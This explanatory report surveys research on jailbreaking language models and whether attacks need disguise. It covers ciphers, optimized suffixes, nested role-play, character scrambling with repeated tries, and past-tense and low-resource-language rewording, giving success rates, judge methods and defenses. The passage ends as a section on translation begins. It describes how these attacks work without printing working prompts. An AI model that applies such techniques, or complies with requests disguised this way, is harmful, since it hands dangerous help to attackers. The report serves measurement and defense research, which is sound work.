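# Do successful jailbreaks need complexity or obfuscation?

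## What counts as complexity in a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. Some attackers write their request in cipher, place it inside layers of fiction or add a string of gibberish found by a search program. Others ask in ordinary words, sometimes in another language, at great length or repeatedly. Whether attackers need the elaborate methods matters for defense because a filter that looks for odd or intricate text will miss jailbreaks in plain language.

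Models learn to refuse late in training. A developer first trains a model to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, which gives it most of its knowledge, including dangerous knowledge. Later training teaches it to follow instructions, and the part called refusal training teaches it to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the classic form of refusal training, which treats each prompt as either safe or unsafe and teaches the model to answer the safe ones fully and refuse the unsafe ones.

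Wording then matters a lot. Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, gave the company's o3 model two short prompts in plain English asking for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The prompts differed only in apparent intent. The model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded a little more like a plan. This is an ambiguous case of a jailbreak, since a fireworks technician might want the same figures.

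For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a method it calls safe-completion, which scores the model's answer instead of classifying the prompt. The training reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison, this made answers to ambiguous requests safer but had little effect on the safety of answers to openly malicious ones. A current model may therefore respond to a risky request with general advice, which is neither a refusal nor the help the attacker wanted, and anyone measuring jailbreak success has to decide how to count such answers.

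### How testers score an attack

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak by its aim, which is to get around restrictions on a model's output. *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical test, which starts with a list of forbidden requests. The tester applies the attack to each request and sends the result to the target model. A judge, which can be a person, a program or another model, then decides whether the answer counts as a successful jailbreak. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts.

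The number of attempts allowed can greatly change an attack's success rate. For example, if each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, an attack that gets one attempt per request will succeed on about 10% of requests. If it gets twenty independent attempts per request, and a request counts as a success when any of the twenty answers is harmful, the rate rises to about 88%. This is because the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance on each attempt, and 1 − 0.9^20 is about 0.88.

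More attempts don't necessarily raise an attack's success rate. If an attack always worked on ten of 100 requests and never on the other ninety, it would score 10% whether it had one attempt or twenty. So you can't tell from a single-attempt score how well an attack would do with repeated attempts.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this in Meta's Llama 2 chat models when they varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. The success rate for a single attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the success rate within 49 attempts rose with temperature. The added randomness gave many requests that had almost no chance of success a small chance, which adds up over 49 attempts.

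The way successes are counted can determine whether a disguised attack looks better or worse than a plain one. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which unaltered requests, sent under many different generation settings, had an 89% success rate against Llama 2, while optimized suffixes (the machine-made gibberish) had a 31% success rate. Each unaltered request had 392 chances to succeed, but each suffix had only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts about 98% of the time.

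Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, watched a ranking flip on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. Rewording the request beat wrapping it in nested science fiction by 32 percentage points when rewording could draw up to 25 answers and the fiction only one. With a limit of five answers each, rewording lost by 50 points. (They also cut the number of separate rewording searches from five to one, so the answer limit may not explain the whole swing.)

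The choice of judge can matter even more. The simplest kind scans the answer for stock phrases of refusal and counts everything else as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested translation into low-resource languages (those with little text in a model's training data) on three small open models. The attack success rate was 96.0% according to the phrase-scanning judge, but 2.7% according to a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was. To find out which judge was wrong, the researchers read 50 final answers from Vicuna. In 31 of them, the model had just translated the request back into English.

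Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with five human raters, who scored 1,361 answers from 0 to 1 for how far each one was a real jailbreak. The phrase-scanning judge overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, and its ranking of the jailbreaks was, if anything, the reverse of the human ranking. The researchers' own grader scores a refusal as 0 and any other answer as the average of its specificity and convincingness. Its average error was about 0.01. These results are a reason to be somewhat suspicious of high scores from early jailbreak research, whether the attack was elaborate or simple.

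Most tests calculate the success rate per request, but *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, calculates it per conversation.

### Strange, long or hidden

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) note in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* that there is no agreed single measure of complexity. They applied a dozen measures, including readability, variety of vocabulary and how far a compression program can shrink the text, to about 104,000 chatbot conversations. Related measures were correlated, but most pairs had almost no correlation. A prompt can therefore be complex by one measure and simple by another. For jailbreaks, it helps to distinguish three properties.

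**Statistical strangeness** is how improbable a text looks to a language model. The usual measure is perplexity. A model works through a text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to each token given those before it. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, gives the formula:

PPL(W) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

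Here W is a text of n tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. Perplexity is higher when the text is less predictable to the model. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10; at 1 in 1,000, it is 1,000.

Perplexity is a poor guide to what the writer of a text is asking for, because a typo can raise it much more than reversing the meaning of a sentence does. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives "This film is good" a perplexity of about 137. Changing "good" to "bad" raises the perplexity to 237, and misspelling "good" with an extra d raises it to 1,045.

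**Length** is the amount of text, and **intricacy** is the number of parts a reader has to keep track of. A long story with characters inside other characters' stories is intricate even when each sentence is ordinary. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts then in circulation, found that they averaged 555 tokens, one and a half times the length of regular prompts.

Some formal measures combine a text's length with its strangeness. *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) defines the complexity of getting a particular output as the length of the shortest possible description of the user's side of a conversation that produces it. Nobody can compute that length exactly, so the paper estimates it from a model's negative log probabilities. Their sum over a text equals the number of tokens times the logarithm of the perplexity, so a bland text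 of 500 tokens with a perplexity of 10 scores about the same as a bizarre one of 167 tokens with a perplexity of 1,000. The measure may be reasonable for estimating an attacker's effort, but it doesn't show which of the two texts a filter would notice.

Whether a request has a **hidden meaning** depends on the reader. A request in cipher has a hidden meaning for anyone who can't decode it. This reference calls strangeness and length surface complexity because a program can measure them without working out what the text asks for. Such measurements can't determine whether a request's meaning is hidden.

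The main types of attack fall in different places on the three scales:

| Attack | Statistically strange? | Long or intricate? | Request hidden from a human reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher or encoding | Yes | Often short, but needs decoding | Yes |
| Optimized suffix | Yes, in the suffix | No | No; the request sits next to the gibberish |
| Nested role-play | Little | Yes | Partly, behind the fiction |
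| Many-shot prompting | Little | Very long | No |
| Low-resource language | Depends on the model that measures it | No | Only from people who can't read the language |
| Conversation that escalates over several turns | Little | Long in total, short at each turn | Partly; early messages look harmless |
| Plain request, repeated | No | No | No |

Researchers often divide jailbreaks into obfuscated and plain ones, but the table shows that the division isn't clean. The harmful request beside an optimized suffix is fully readable, even though the suffix itself looks heavily obfuscated. Many-shot prompting shows that a prompt can be long without being disguised. It fills the prompt with made-up examples of an assistant complying, so that the model continues the pattern. The result can be far longer than a normal message, but anyone could read it and see what the attacker wants.

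Low-resource languages are the most awkward case. A request in Zulu is plain to millions of people, but a filter that measures perplexity with a model built on English may score it as noise. The request's apparent strangeness then comes partly from the model used to measure it. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), a study of detecting machine-written text, found that detection across languages got worse with GPT-2 as the measuring model. It attributes this to GPT-2's heavily English training, which makes its probability estimates for other languages weaker and less stable.

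In this report, a disguised attack hides the request or wraps it in elaborate structure, whether by cipher, nested role-play or optimized string. A plain attack uses ordinary language and leaves the request visible to a human reader. Many-shot prompts and translated requests count as plain, with the reservations above.

### Two explanations of why jailbreaks work

*Jailbroken* (Wei et al., 2023), the most widely used account of jailbreaks, proposes two ways in which safety training fails. Neither is defined in terms of complexity.

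Wei and colleagues call one of their two explanations for why jailbreaks work "competing objectives". Developers train a model to follow instructions, be helpful, and be safe, and these aims usually agree. An attacker looks for a request on which they conflict, then adds weight to helpfulness. For instance, some attacks give the model harmless-looking instructions about the form of its answer that leave little room for a refusal. Wei and colleagues suggest that the model follows them partly because training penalizes refusing harmless instructions. Role-play exploits the same conflict, according to NIST, which has adopted both explanations in its own classification of attacks.

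The other explanation is mismatched generalization. A model learns its general abilities from a vast and varied body of text, while its safety training uses much less data and covers fewer kinds of input. The model can therefore understand some inputs that its safety training didn't cover. NIST puts encodings, ciphers and translation into less common languages in this category.

Complexity is one way to exploit either weakness. An elaborate persona can strengthen the appeal to helpfulness, and a cipher can move a request outside what safety training covered. But a single sentence claiming an educational purpose also appeals to helpfulness, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) lists such a claim as an example of competing objectives. Ordinary speech can also exploit mismatched generalization when it is in another language or, as later tests found, in the past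 tense.

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested 520 harmful requests on the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Fewer than 1% succeeded in English, but 53% succeeded when machine-translated into Zulu with no other jailbreak text added. An attacker who could pick the best of four low-resource languages succeeded on 79%. A standard text encoding, which looks far stranger than Zulu, succeeded on only 0.19%. The researchers suspected that OpenAI had already trained the model against encodings. That would fit the theory that success depends on whether safety training covered the input, rather than on how odd the input looks.

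These figures are better evidence about refusals than about harm, because the human judges counted any on-topic answer that engaged with the request. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result, they found the answers mostly vacuous or incoherent. The gap has since narrowed. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that simple translation no longer gets past the safeguards of the models it tested.

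That history suggests how complexity might become useful without being essential. As developers extend safety training to one simple trick after another, the remaining gaps may take more complex attacks to reach. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* starts from this idea and hypothesizes that attacks which fail individually can succeed in combination. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the two explanations as a prominent hypothesis that needs refining, and says the specific reasons safeguards fail remain poorly understood.

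Repetition fits neither explanation very well. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, unaltered, 100 times each at an ordinary temperature. By the stricter judge's count, half of the requests got a harmful answer at least once. Since the prompts never changed, this shows that whether a model refuses can depend on chance. Llama 2 is old and small, though, so the rate is weak evidence about current models.

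"Do jailbreaks need complexity?" is therefore three questions that call for different evidence. The first is whether complexity is necessary. For any given model, a plain attack that produces answers that a strict judge rates as harmful is enough to show that it isn't. The second is whether complexity helps, which requires comparing disguised and plain attacks on the same model, with the same requests, judge and number of attempts. The third is whether a defender can use complexity to detect jailbreaks. This depends as much on harmless prompts as on jailbreaks, because people also send chatbots typos, long documents and messages in Zulu.

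## Laboratory tests of disguised requests

The best-known tests of disguised attacks date from 2023 and 2024. Developers have since replaced the commercial models they targeted, so the success rates are out of date, but the experiments still show how each kind of disguise works. Newer tests of the same attacks often use small open models, which anyone can download and query thousands of times.

### Ciphers and encodings

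Ciphers exploit mismatched generalization, the gap between what a model can read and what its refusal training covered. They work only on fairly capable models, because the model must decode the request to answer it.

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, tested disguised requests with a method called CipherChat. They told the model that the conversation would be in cipher, explained the cipher and gave three enciphered examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. They tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 199 requests in each of 11 areas, such as crime and privacy, in both English and Chinese. GPT-4 also judged the responses, and human checks found its verdicts on the crime requests about 96% accurate.

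GPT-4 gave no unsafe answers to the English crime requests when they were written plainly, but it gave unsafe answers to 55% of them in Morse code and 73% in a simple letter-substitution cipher. GPT-3.5 couldn't hold a sensible conversation in either, so these disguises didn't work on it. An invented cipher that couldn't have been in GPT-4's training data also failed, even with more than ten examples.

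The most revealing test used no cipher. The researchers kept the talk of ciphers and the examples of compliance but wrote the whole prompt, including the request, in ordinary English. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 71% of the time, almost as often as with the best real cipher. The rate fell to 3% without the examples and to 1% without the talk of ciphers. The attack still counts as disguised under this report's definition because its structure is elaborate, but anyone reading the prompt would see the request.

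The researchers also replaced the harmful examples with harmless ones. The version in ordinary English dropped to 1%, while the letter-substitution cipher still reached 26% and Morse code 40%. Encoding could therefore help by itself, but it added almost nothing when the harmful examples were present. Models that could read a code weren't always vulnerable to it. Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the same period, gave sensible replies in one numerical code 96% of the time and never gave an unsafe one.

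Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested a method related to the cipher, which presents the request as computer code for the model to complete. They made up to 100 attempts at each of 100 requests on three small open models from 2024, and used GPT-5 mini to judge the results. The method succeeded on 95% to 97% of the requests, and about half of individual attempts worked. In August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* described encrypted instructions that got past safeguards in both chatbots. The Gemini instructions were entered directly into the chat, but the Grok instructions were injected through web content, so that case was not an ordinary jailbreak.

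### Optimized suffixes

A program finds an optimized suffix by searching. It attaches a string of tokens to a harmful request and measures the probability that the model will begin its answer by agreeing. A model that has begun by agreeing tends to go on and answer. The program swaps tokens, keeps the swaps that raise this probability and repeats this for hundreds of rounds. Since the search doesn't reward readable text, the resulting suffix is usually gibberish with a high perplexity.

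The program needs access to the model's internal calculations to choose good swaps, and outsiders don't have that access for commercial chatbots. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, avoided this problem by running the search on open models and then trying the suffixes on commercial ones. They used 388 harmful requests and counted a success when the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, which is a looser standard than scoring how specific the answer is.

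| Target model (2023) | Plain request | With one suffix | With any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

The single-suffix column is a fairer test than the last column, which gives the attacker up to four chances per request and so isn't comparable with the first. The researchers took one answer per prompt from the OpenAI and Anthropic models and set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness that an attacker could exploit by asking repeatedly. The suffix clearly helped on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but did almost nothing on Claude 2, although it worked on 37.6% of requests to an earlier Claude model.

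When Zou and colleagues joined three gibberish suffixes into one long string, the success rate rose to 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but fell to 24.2% on GPT-4, because GPT-4 more often failed to parse the prompt and replied with a request for clarification. One of the researchers also spent up to 30 seconds rewording the readable part of each request that GPT-3.5 still refused, after which nearly all of them worked.

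Nguyen and colleagues tried optimized suffixes on a newer target, Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese open model from 2025. With one answer per request, their stricter judge rated the suffixes successful on 28% of 50 requests and the same requests without a suffix successful on none. The suffixes' success rate was 74% under the phrase-scanning judge. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports a 100% success rate on 40 models, using suffixes that averaged about seven tokens.

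A suffix's success against a model whose internals are open is weak evidence that a commercial chatbot is vulnerable. The attack works on the chatbot only if the suffix transfers, and the Claude 2 result shows that it may not.

### Role-play and nested fiction

In a role-play attack, the user asks the model to answer as a character who has no rules, or to write a story whose characters give the forbidden information. Refusing then means disobeying the instruction to stay in character.

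The largest early test, *Do Anything Now*, used jailbreak prompts that people were sharing online. Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 of them, posted between December 2022 and December 2023. Many relied on personas, often combined with other tricks. The researchers chose five prompts from each of the 11 main families and paired them with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They tried every pairing five times on each of six models, which produced 107,250 samples per model. An answer counted as a success only if it addressed the question itself rather than describing the topic in general.

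The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered the questions 41% of the time without a jailbreak and 68.5% of the time with an average jailbreak prompt. The best prompt for each kind of question reached 99.8% on average. The rate without a jailbreak was high partly because the questions covered matters such as legal opinions and political lobbying, which the model would usually discuss anyway. Jailbreaks made a much larger difference on illegal activity, where they raised the rate from 5% to 52%.

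On some models and topics, a persona barely helped the jailbreak or even made it less effective. Google's PaLM 2 rose only from 53% to 55.5% on average. On political lobbying, GPT-3.5 answered less often with the jailbreak prompts than without them. In one case, the model declined to write campaign emails because they had nothing to do with the character it was playing.

Longer prompts didn't clearly do better than shorter ones. Shen and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.16) between prompt length and success, which could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.26).

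By the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, these well-known prompts had become less effective overall than asking the questions plainly. Their average success rate was 10%, while the plain questions still got answers 42% of the time. The model refused even simple arithmetic when it came with one of these prompts, so the researchers suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognized the prompts themselves.

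The safeguard was easy to disrupt, at least for the strongest prompts. Adding typos to 10% of the words raised the highest success rate from 48% to 86%. But the researchers tried six ways of rewording the prompts, and the average prompt did worse than the plain question with all six.

A more recent test used nested fiction, in which characters invent further characters and stories. Nguyen and colleagues tried 50 requests on Qwen3-8B, with one answer per request. According to the stricter judge, the nested fiction succeeded on 50% of the requests, while the plain versions never succeeded. Another judge, a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, put the fiction's success rate at 0%. The researchers suggest that the classifier may react to the narrative form, but they had no independent labels to show which judge was right. When instructions are scattered through a story, it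 is hard to judge how much help the answer gives.

### Scrambled text and many tries

The fourth kind of disguise leaves the request recognizable. For *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that randomly shuffles a request's letters, changes capitals and alters characters. It sends the scrambled request to the model and checks the answer. If the model refuses, the program scrambles the original again and retries, up to N attempts.

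The researchers tested eight systems with 159 harmful requests. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the researchers then read everything it had flagged. They counted an answer that gave relevant information even if it was incomplete. These are the results for three leading models of 2024:

| Target model | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
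| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

A single plain request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Running the attack a hundred times on every request cost about $9 in total on GPT-4o, including the judge.

The growth is regular enough to predict. Hughes and colleagues fitted it with a power law, where ASR is the attack success rate written as a fraction and a and b are constants for each model:

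−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the left side is about 0.89 at 100 tries, 0.47 at 1,000 and 0.25 at 10,000, so it nearly halves each time the number of tries grows tenfold. The researchers used only the first 1,000 tries to forecast the success rate at 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

The slow growth makes sense if some requests are much harder to break than others. If every request had the same chance of success per try, the share still unbroken would fall by the same proportion with each try. When the chances vary, the easy requests succeed early and mostly hard ones remain, so the share falls more slowly. Any attack that involves chance and allows retries could produce a similar curve, with or without scrambling.

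In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that the curve is a true power law. In his model, each request has its own level of difficulty, and each random alteration raises or lowers the barrier to a harmful answer. The model predicts that the exponent slowly increases with N, so at large N the share of unbroken requests shrinks faster than a fixed power law implies. Biroli fitted it to five open language models using up to 100 alterations per request, and it predicted results at 10,000. Most of these experiments added noise to the language model's internal representation of the text, but a check with scrambled characters followed the same pattern. If Biroli is right, a defender who extrapolates from a short test with a fixed power law may underestimate how many requests a patient attacker can break.

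If particular kinds of scrambling made jailbreaks succeed, the successful prompts should have something in common. Hughes and colleagues gave models lists of scrambled prompts that had worked and lists of ones that had failed, and asked them to describe each list. The descriptions showed no recognizable difference. The researchers also found no significant relationship between the type of scrambling and the subject of the request. The first check is rather weak, because a model could miss a subtle statistical pattern in its own failures.

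Replaying the successful prompts gave firmer evidence that luck played a large part in each success, though scrambling a prompt could improve the attacker's odds. At a temperature of 1, a prompt that had worked once worked again only 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Disguise or repetition?

An attacker who tries thousands of times might succeed without scrambling anything. To test this, Hughes and colleagues sent each request 500 times unchanged and compared the results with 500 scrambled tries. Scrambling succeeded with about 3.5 times as many requests as repetition alone on two of the three leading models, and with 22 times as many on the third. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, scrambling succeeded with 24% of the requests and repetition alone with about 7%.

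At temperature zero, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, repeating an unchanged request had almost no benefit on most models. Scrambled requests kept working, though their success rate fell by between less than one percentage point on Claude 3 Opus and 28 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Hughes and colleagues conclude that scrambling works mainly by adding variety, because each version is a slightly different input and gives the model another chance to comply. Hiding the request contributes little, since the researchers designed the scrambling to keep the request intelligible.

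If variety is what matters, rewording a request in normal language should help too. Zhang and colleagues compared the options on Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, making 100 tries at each of 100 requests. They tested the model undefended and with two defenses. The first is a self-check, an instruction to the model to assess a request before answering it. The second is a guard classifier, a separate model that screens prompts for harmful content. The table shows how many of the 100 requests got a harmful answer at least once.

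| Form of the request | No added defense | Self-check | Guard classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, same words every time | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Paraphrased differently each time | 69 | Not tested | 52 |
| Scrambled differently each time | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Written as code, same every time | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Written as code, paraphrased each time | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Without an added defense, repetition alone succeeded on more than half of the requests. Paraphrasing succeeded on more and scrambling on more still, so on this model disguise helped beyond just varying the wording. The code version was also quicker, with half of its attempts succeeding compared with 11% of the scrambled ones. This matters to an attacker who expects the provider to notice many refused requests.

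The defenses changed how the disguises ranked, and a disguise that worked against one defense could fail against another. Against the guard classifier, ordinary paraphrases succeeded on 52 requests and scrambled text on only 16. Turning the paraphrases into code raised the count to 57, a difference that could be due to chance. Against the self-check, the code disguise was by far the best option tried, and scrambling did no better than the plain request.

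The code attack's 67 successes against the self-check also overstate how much usable help it produced. Zhang and colleagues found that only 24 of the 67 answers contained specifics that someone could act on. Disguising a request can itself make answers worse, an effect known as the jailbreak tax, but this count doesn't separate that effect from others. The same attack was less successful against the self-check on two other small models, where it succeeded on 22 and 15 requests by the looser standard used for the 67.

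Unequal numbers of tries can easily hide the advantage of disguising a request. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues on Llama 2, with one answer per request, optimized suffixes succeeded on 18% of requests, nested fiction on 30%, and unchanged requests on none. In 100 tries, unchanged requests reached 50% (about 42% when one of the researchers informally read through the answers), which is higher than either disguise reached with one.

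The experiments leave little doubt that disguise can be enough to make a jailbreak succeed. In the CipherChat test, GPT-4 refused every plain crime request but answered most of them when they were written in cipher. The experiments are much weaker evidence that disguise is necessary, because few of them give a plain-language attack as many attempts as a disguised one. CipherChat and the suffix experiments compare a carefully built attack with a plain request that nobody had tried to improve.

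Even an equal number of attempts doesn't fully show whether a request needs a disguise. In the Llama-3.1-8B test, 48 requests still failed after 100 plain attempts in the same words, but paraphrasing alone reduced the number of failures to 31. A failed baseline rules out only the wording tested, and an attacker could try many others in ordinary language.

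## Laboratory tests of single plain requests

When a model refuses a harmful request, the attacker can reword it and ask again. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested a very small change, turning each request into a question about how people did the same thing in the past. This is a plain attack because the wording is ordinary and a human reader can see the subject.

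### Asking in the past tense

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten kinds of harm, such as fraud, malware and harassment. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap older model, wrote 20 past-tense versions of each request. A request counted as a success if any of its 20 versions got a harmful answer. The researchers left out other known tricks, such as telling the model how to begin its answer, to test the rewording alone.

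Three judges scored the answers. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how fully it broke safety guidelines and fulfilled the request. Llama-3 70B, an open Meta model, was instructed to call an answer unsafe only if it gave specific harmful details. The third judge scanned the answers for phrases. The table leaves out its scores, which were often too high. For example, it counted 34% of plain requests to GPT-4o mini as successes, while the other two judges counted 1%.

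| Target model (2024) | Plain request, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama-3 judge | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |
| o1-mini (OpenAI) | 3% | 84% | 50% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
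| Gemma-2 9B (Google) | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini (Microsoft) | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| Llama-3 8B (Meta) | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |

Allowing 20 tries helped, but a single past-tense version still succeeded on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o, according to the GPT-4 judge. On many models, the success rate began to level off after about ten tries. When the researchers allowed 100 tries on 50 requests from another test set, every request to GPT-4o eventually succeeded.

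The future-tense test helps separate the effect of the tense from the effects of rewording and retrying. GPT-3.5 Turbo again wrote 20 versions of each request, but as questions about the future. These succeeded on 61% of requests to GPT-4o, so much of the rise from 1% didn't require the past tense. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the future tense reached only 5% and the past tense 53%, so nearly all of the effect there depended on the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the past tense may work better because refusal training includes more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or because models treat questions about history as more innocent.

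The researchers also tried optimized suffixes that an earlier project had built against Vicuna. By the Llama-3 judge's count, the suffixes succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same rate as the past tense. On GPT-4o, the suffixes succeeded on 1% and the past tense on 65%. OpenAI had apparently made its newer model resistant to the well-known suffix attack but not to past-tense requests. Suffixes optimized against GPT-4o itself might have done better. Past-tense requests succeeded most often on R2D2, an open model trained specifically to resist suffix attacks, although it also answered many of the plain requests.

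### History lesson or harmful answer?

Rewording a request as a question about the past may also make it milder. Someone who asks how people used to commit a type of fraud might be satisfied with a general historical account. Both model judges scored the answers against the original request instead of the reworded question, which should have excluded most of the harmless historical answers, but probably not all of them. On GPT-4o, the judge with stricter instructions about specific details counted 23 fewer successes per 100 requests than the other.

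The problem was clearest with o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models that work through a request before answering. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that many of the answers counted as jailbreaks were less useful to an attacker. When the original request was for a harmful article, for instance, the model sometimes gave general information about how to write one, and it didn't always supply a detailed recipe. They concluded that reasoning had made the answers less informative without making refusals much more common, and they called for finer measures of usefulness.

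Putting a request in the past tense worked almost every time for hacking, fraud and economic harm, but less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain more telltale words. They also noticed that the attack worked less well on very specific tasks, such as writing a poem glorifying a particular event, than on requests for general knowledge. Instructions for making a weapon are about as dangerous in the past tense as in the present, but an account of how people once spread a false story is much less useful to someone who wants a new one written.

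OpenAI also used an input filter to block potentially harmful requests to the o1 models. It stopped 78% of the present-tense requests on average but only 27% of the past-tense ones, even though the researchers hadn't tried to get around it.

### Repairing the gap

Andriushchenko and Flammarion consider the past tense a case of mismatched generalization, in which refusal training doesn't cover an input that the model understands. If they are right, adding past-tense examples to the training should help. To test this, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, mixed with ordinary conversations in different proportions. They then tested the model on the other 50 requests and measured how often it wrongly refused 100 borderline but harmless requests on the same topics.

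The past-tense attack had a 74% success rate against the original model, as judged by GPT-4, and the model wrongly refused 3% of the borderline requests. When refusals made up 2% of the new training data, the attack's success rate fell to 24% and wrongful refusals rose to 6%. At 5% of the data, the attack's success rate fell to 0%, but the model wrongly refused 22% of the borderline requests. At 30%, wrongful refusals reached 61%.

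The smallest dose seems to offer a reasonable trade-off. Llama-3 8B, the most resistant model in the main test, had a similar attack success rate of 27% but wrongly refused 19% of the borderline requests. The researchers expect more data to improve the trade-off further, and a company with far more than 394 training examples could presumably do better. The wrongful refusals were also measured only on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so they are weak evidence about everyday use. Still, the experiment fixed the model's weakness to one kind of rewording that the researchers already knew about, and didn't test whether the model would then resist other kinds.

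### The past tense on newer models

Said and Sani (2025) ran a similar test on three leading models from late 2025 in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*. They wrote 60 requests based on threats in Nigeria, including online fraud, homemade guns, exam cheating and tampering with utility meters. Each request had versions in the present, past and future tense, plus a convoluted one that mixed past and future. Native speakers also wrote every version in Hausa, a major West African language with relatively little text online. Each model answered each version once, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers. The table gives the share of unsafe answers.

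| Target model | English, present | English, past | English, future | Hausa, present | Hausa, past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 83% | 37% | 70% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73% | 92% | 58% | 67% | 83% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60% | 85% | 43% | 52% | 78% |

The past tense raised the rate of unsafe answers on all three models and in both languages. Across both languages, the convoluted version was less effective than the simple past tense, getting unsafe answers 72% of the time compared with 84%. The present tense got them 60% of the time.

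These rates aren't comparable with the 2024 ones, and they don't mean that the newer models are easier to jailbreak. More than half of the English requests got an unsafe answer even in the present tense, which suggests that many, such as questions about exam cheating, were mild enough for the models to discuss anyway. The most common type of unsafe answer presented usable information as history, so the doubt about milder requests applies here too. Two human experts checked 270 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 87% of them. In most of the disagreements, the judge had missed something harmful. The check supports the judge's use of the scoring rules, but it doesn't show that the requests were serious. The study does show that a model's answer could still depend heavily on tense more than a year after the first paper drew attention to the problem.

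The effect may extend to images. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) tested past-tense requests on three image generators, including Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, and found that future-tense requests again succeeded less often. One past-tense rewording succeeded about 34% of the time on average. A longer procedure, which added more historical framing after each refusal and asked for worse material after each success, reached 62%. The abstract gives higher rates, between 67% and 100% depending on the generator, so the order of the methods is more reliable than the exact figures.

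### Asking in another language

Translation leaves the request as harmful as it was, so it avoids the doubt about milder questions. However, both the prompt and the answer can lose their meaning in translation.

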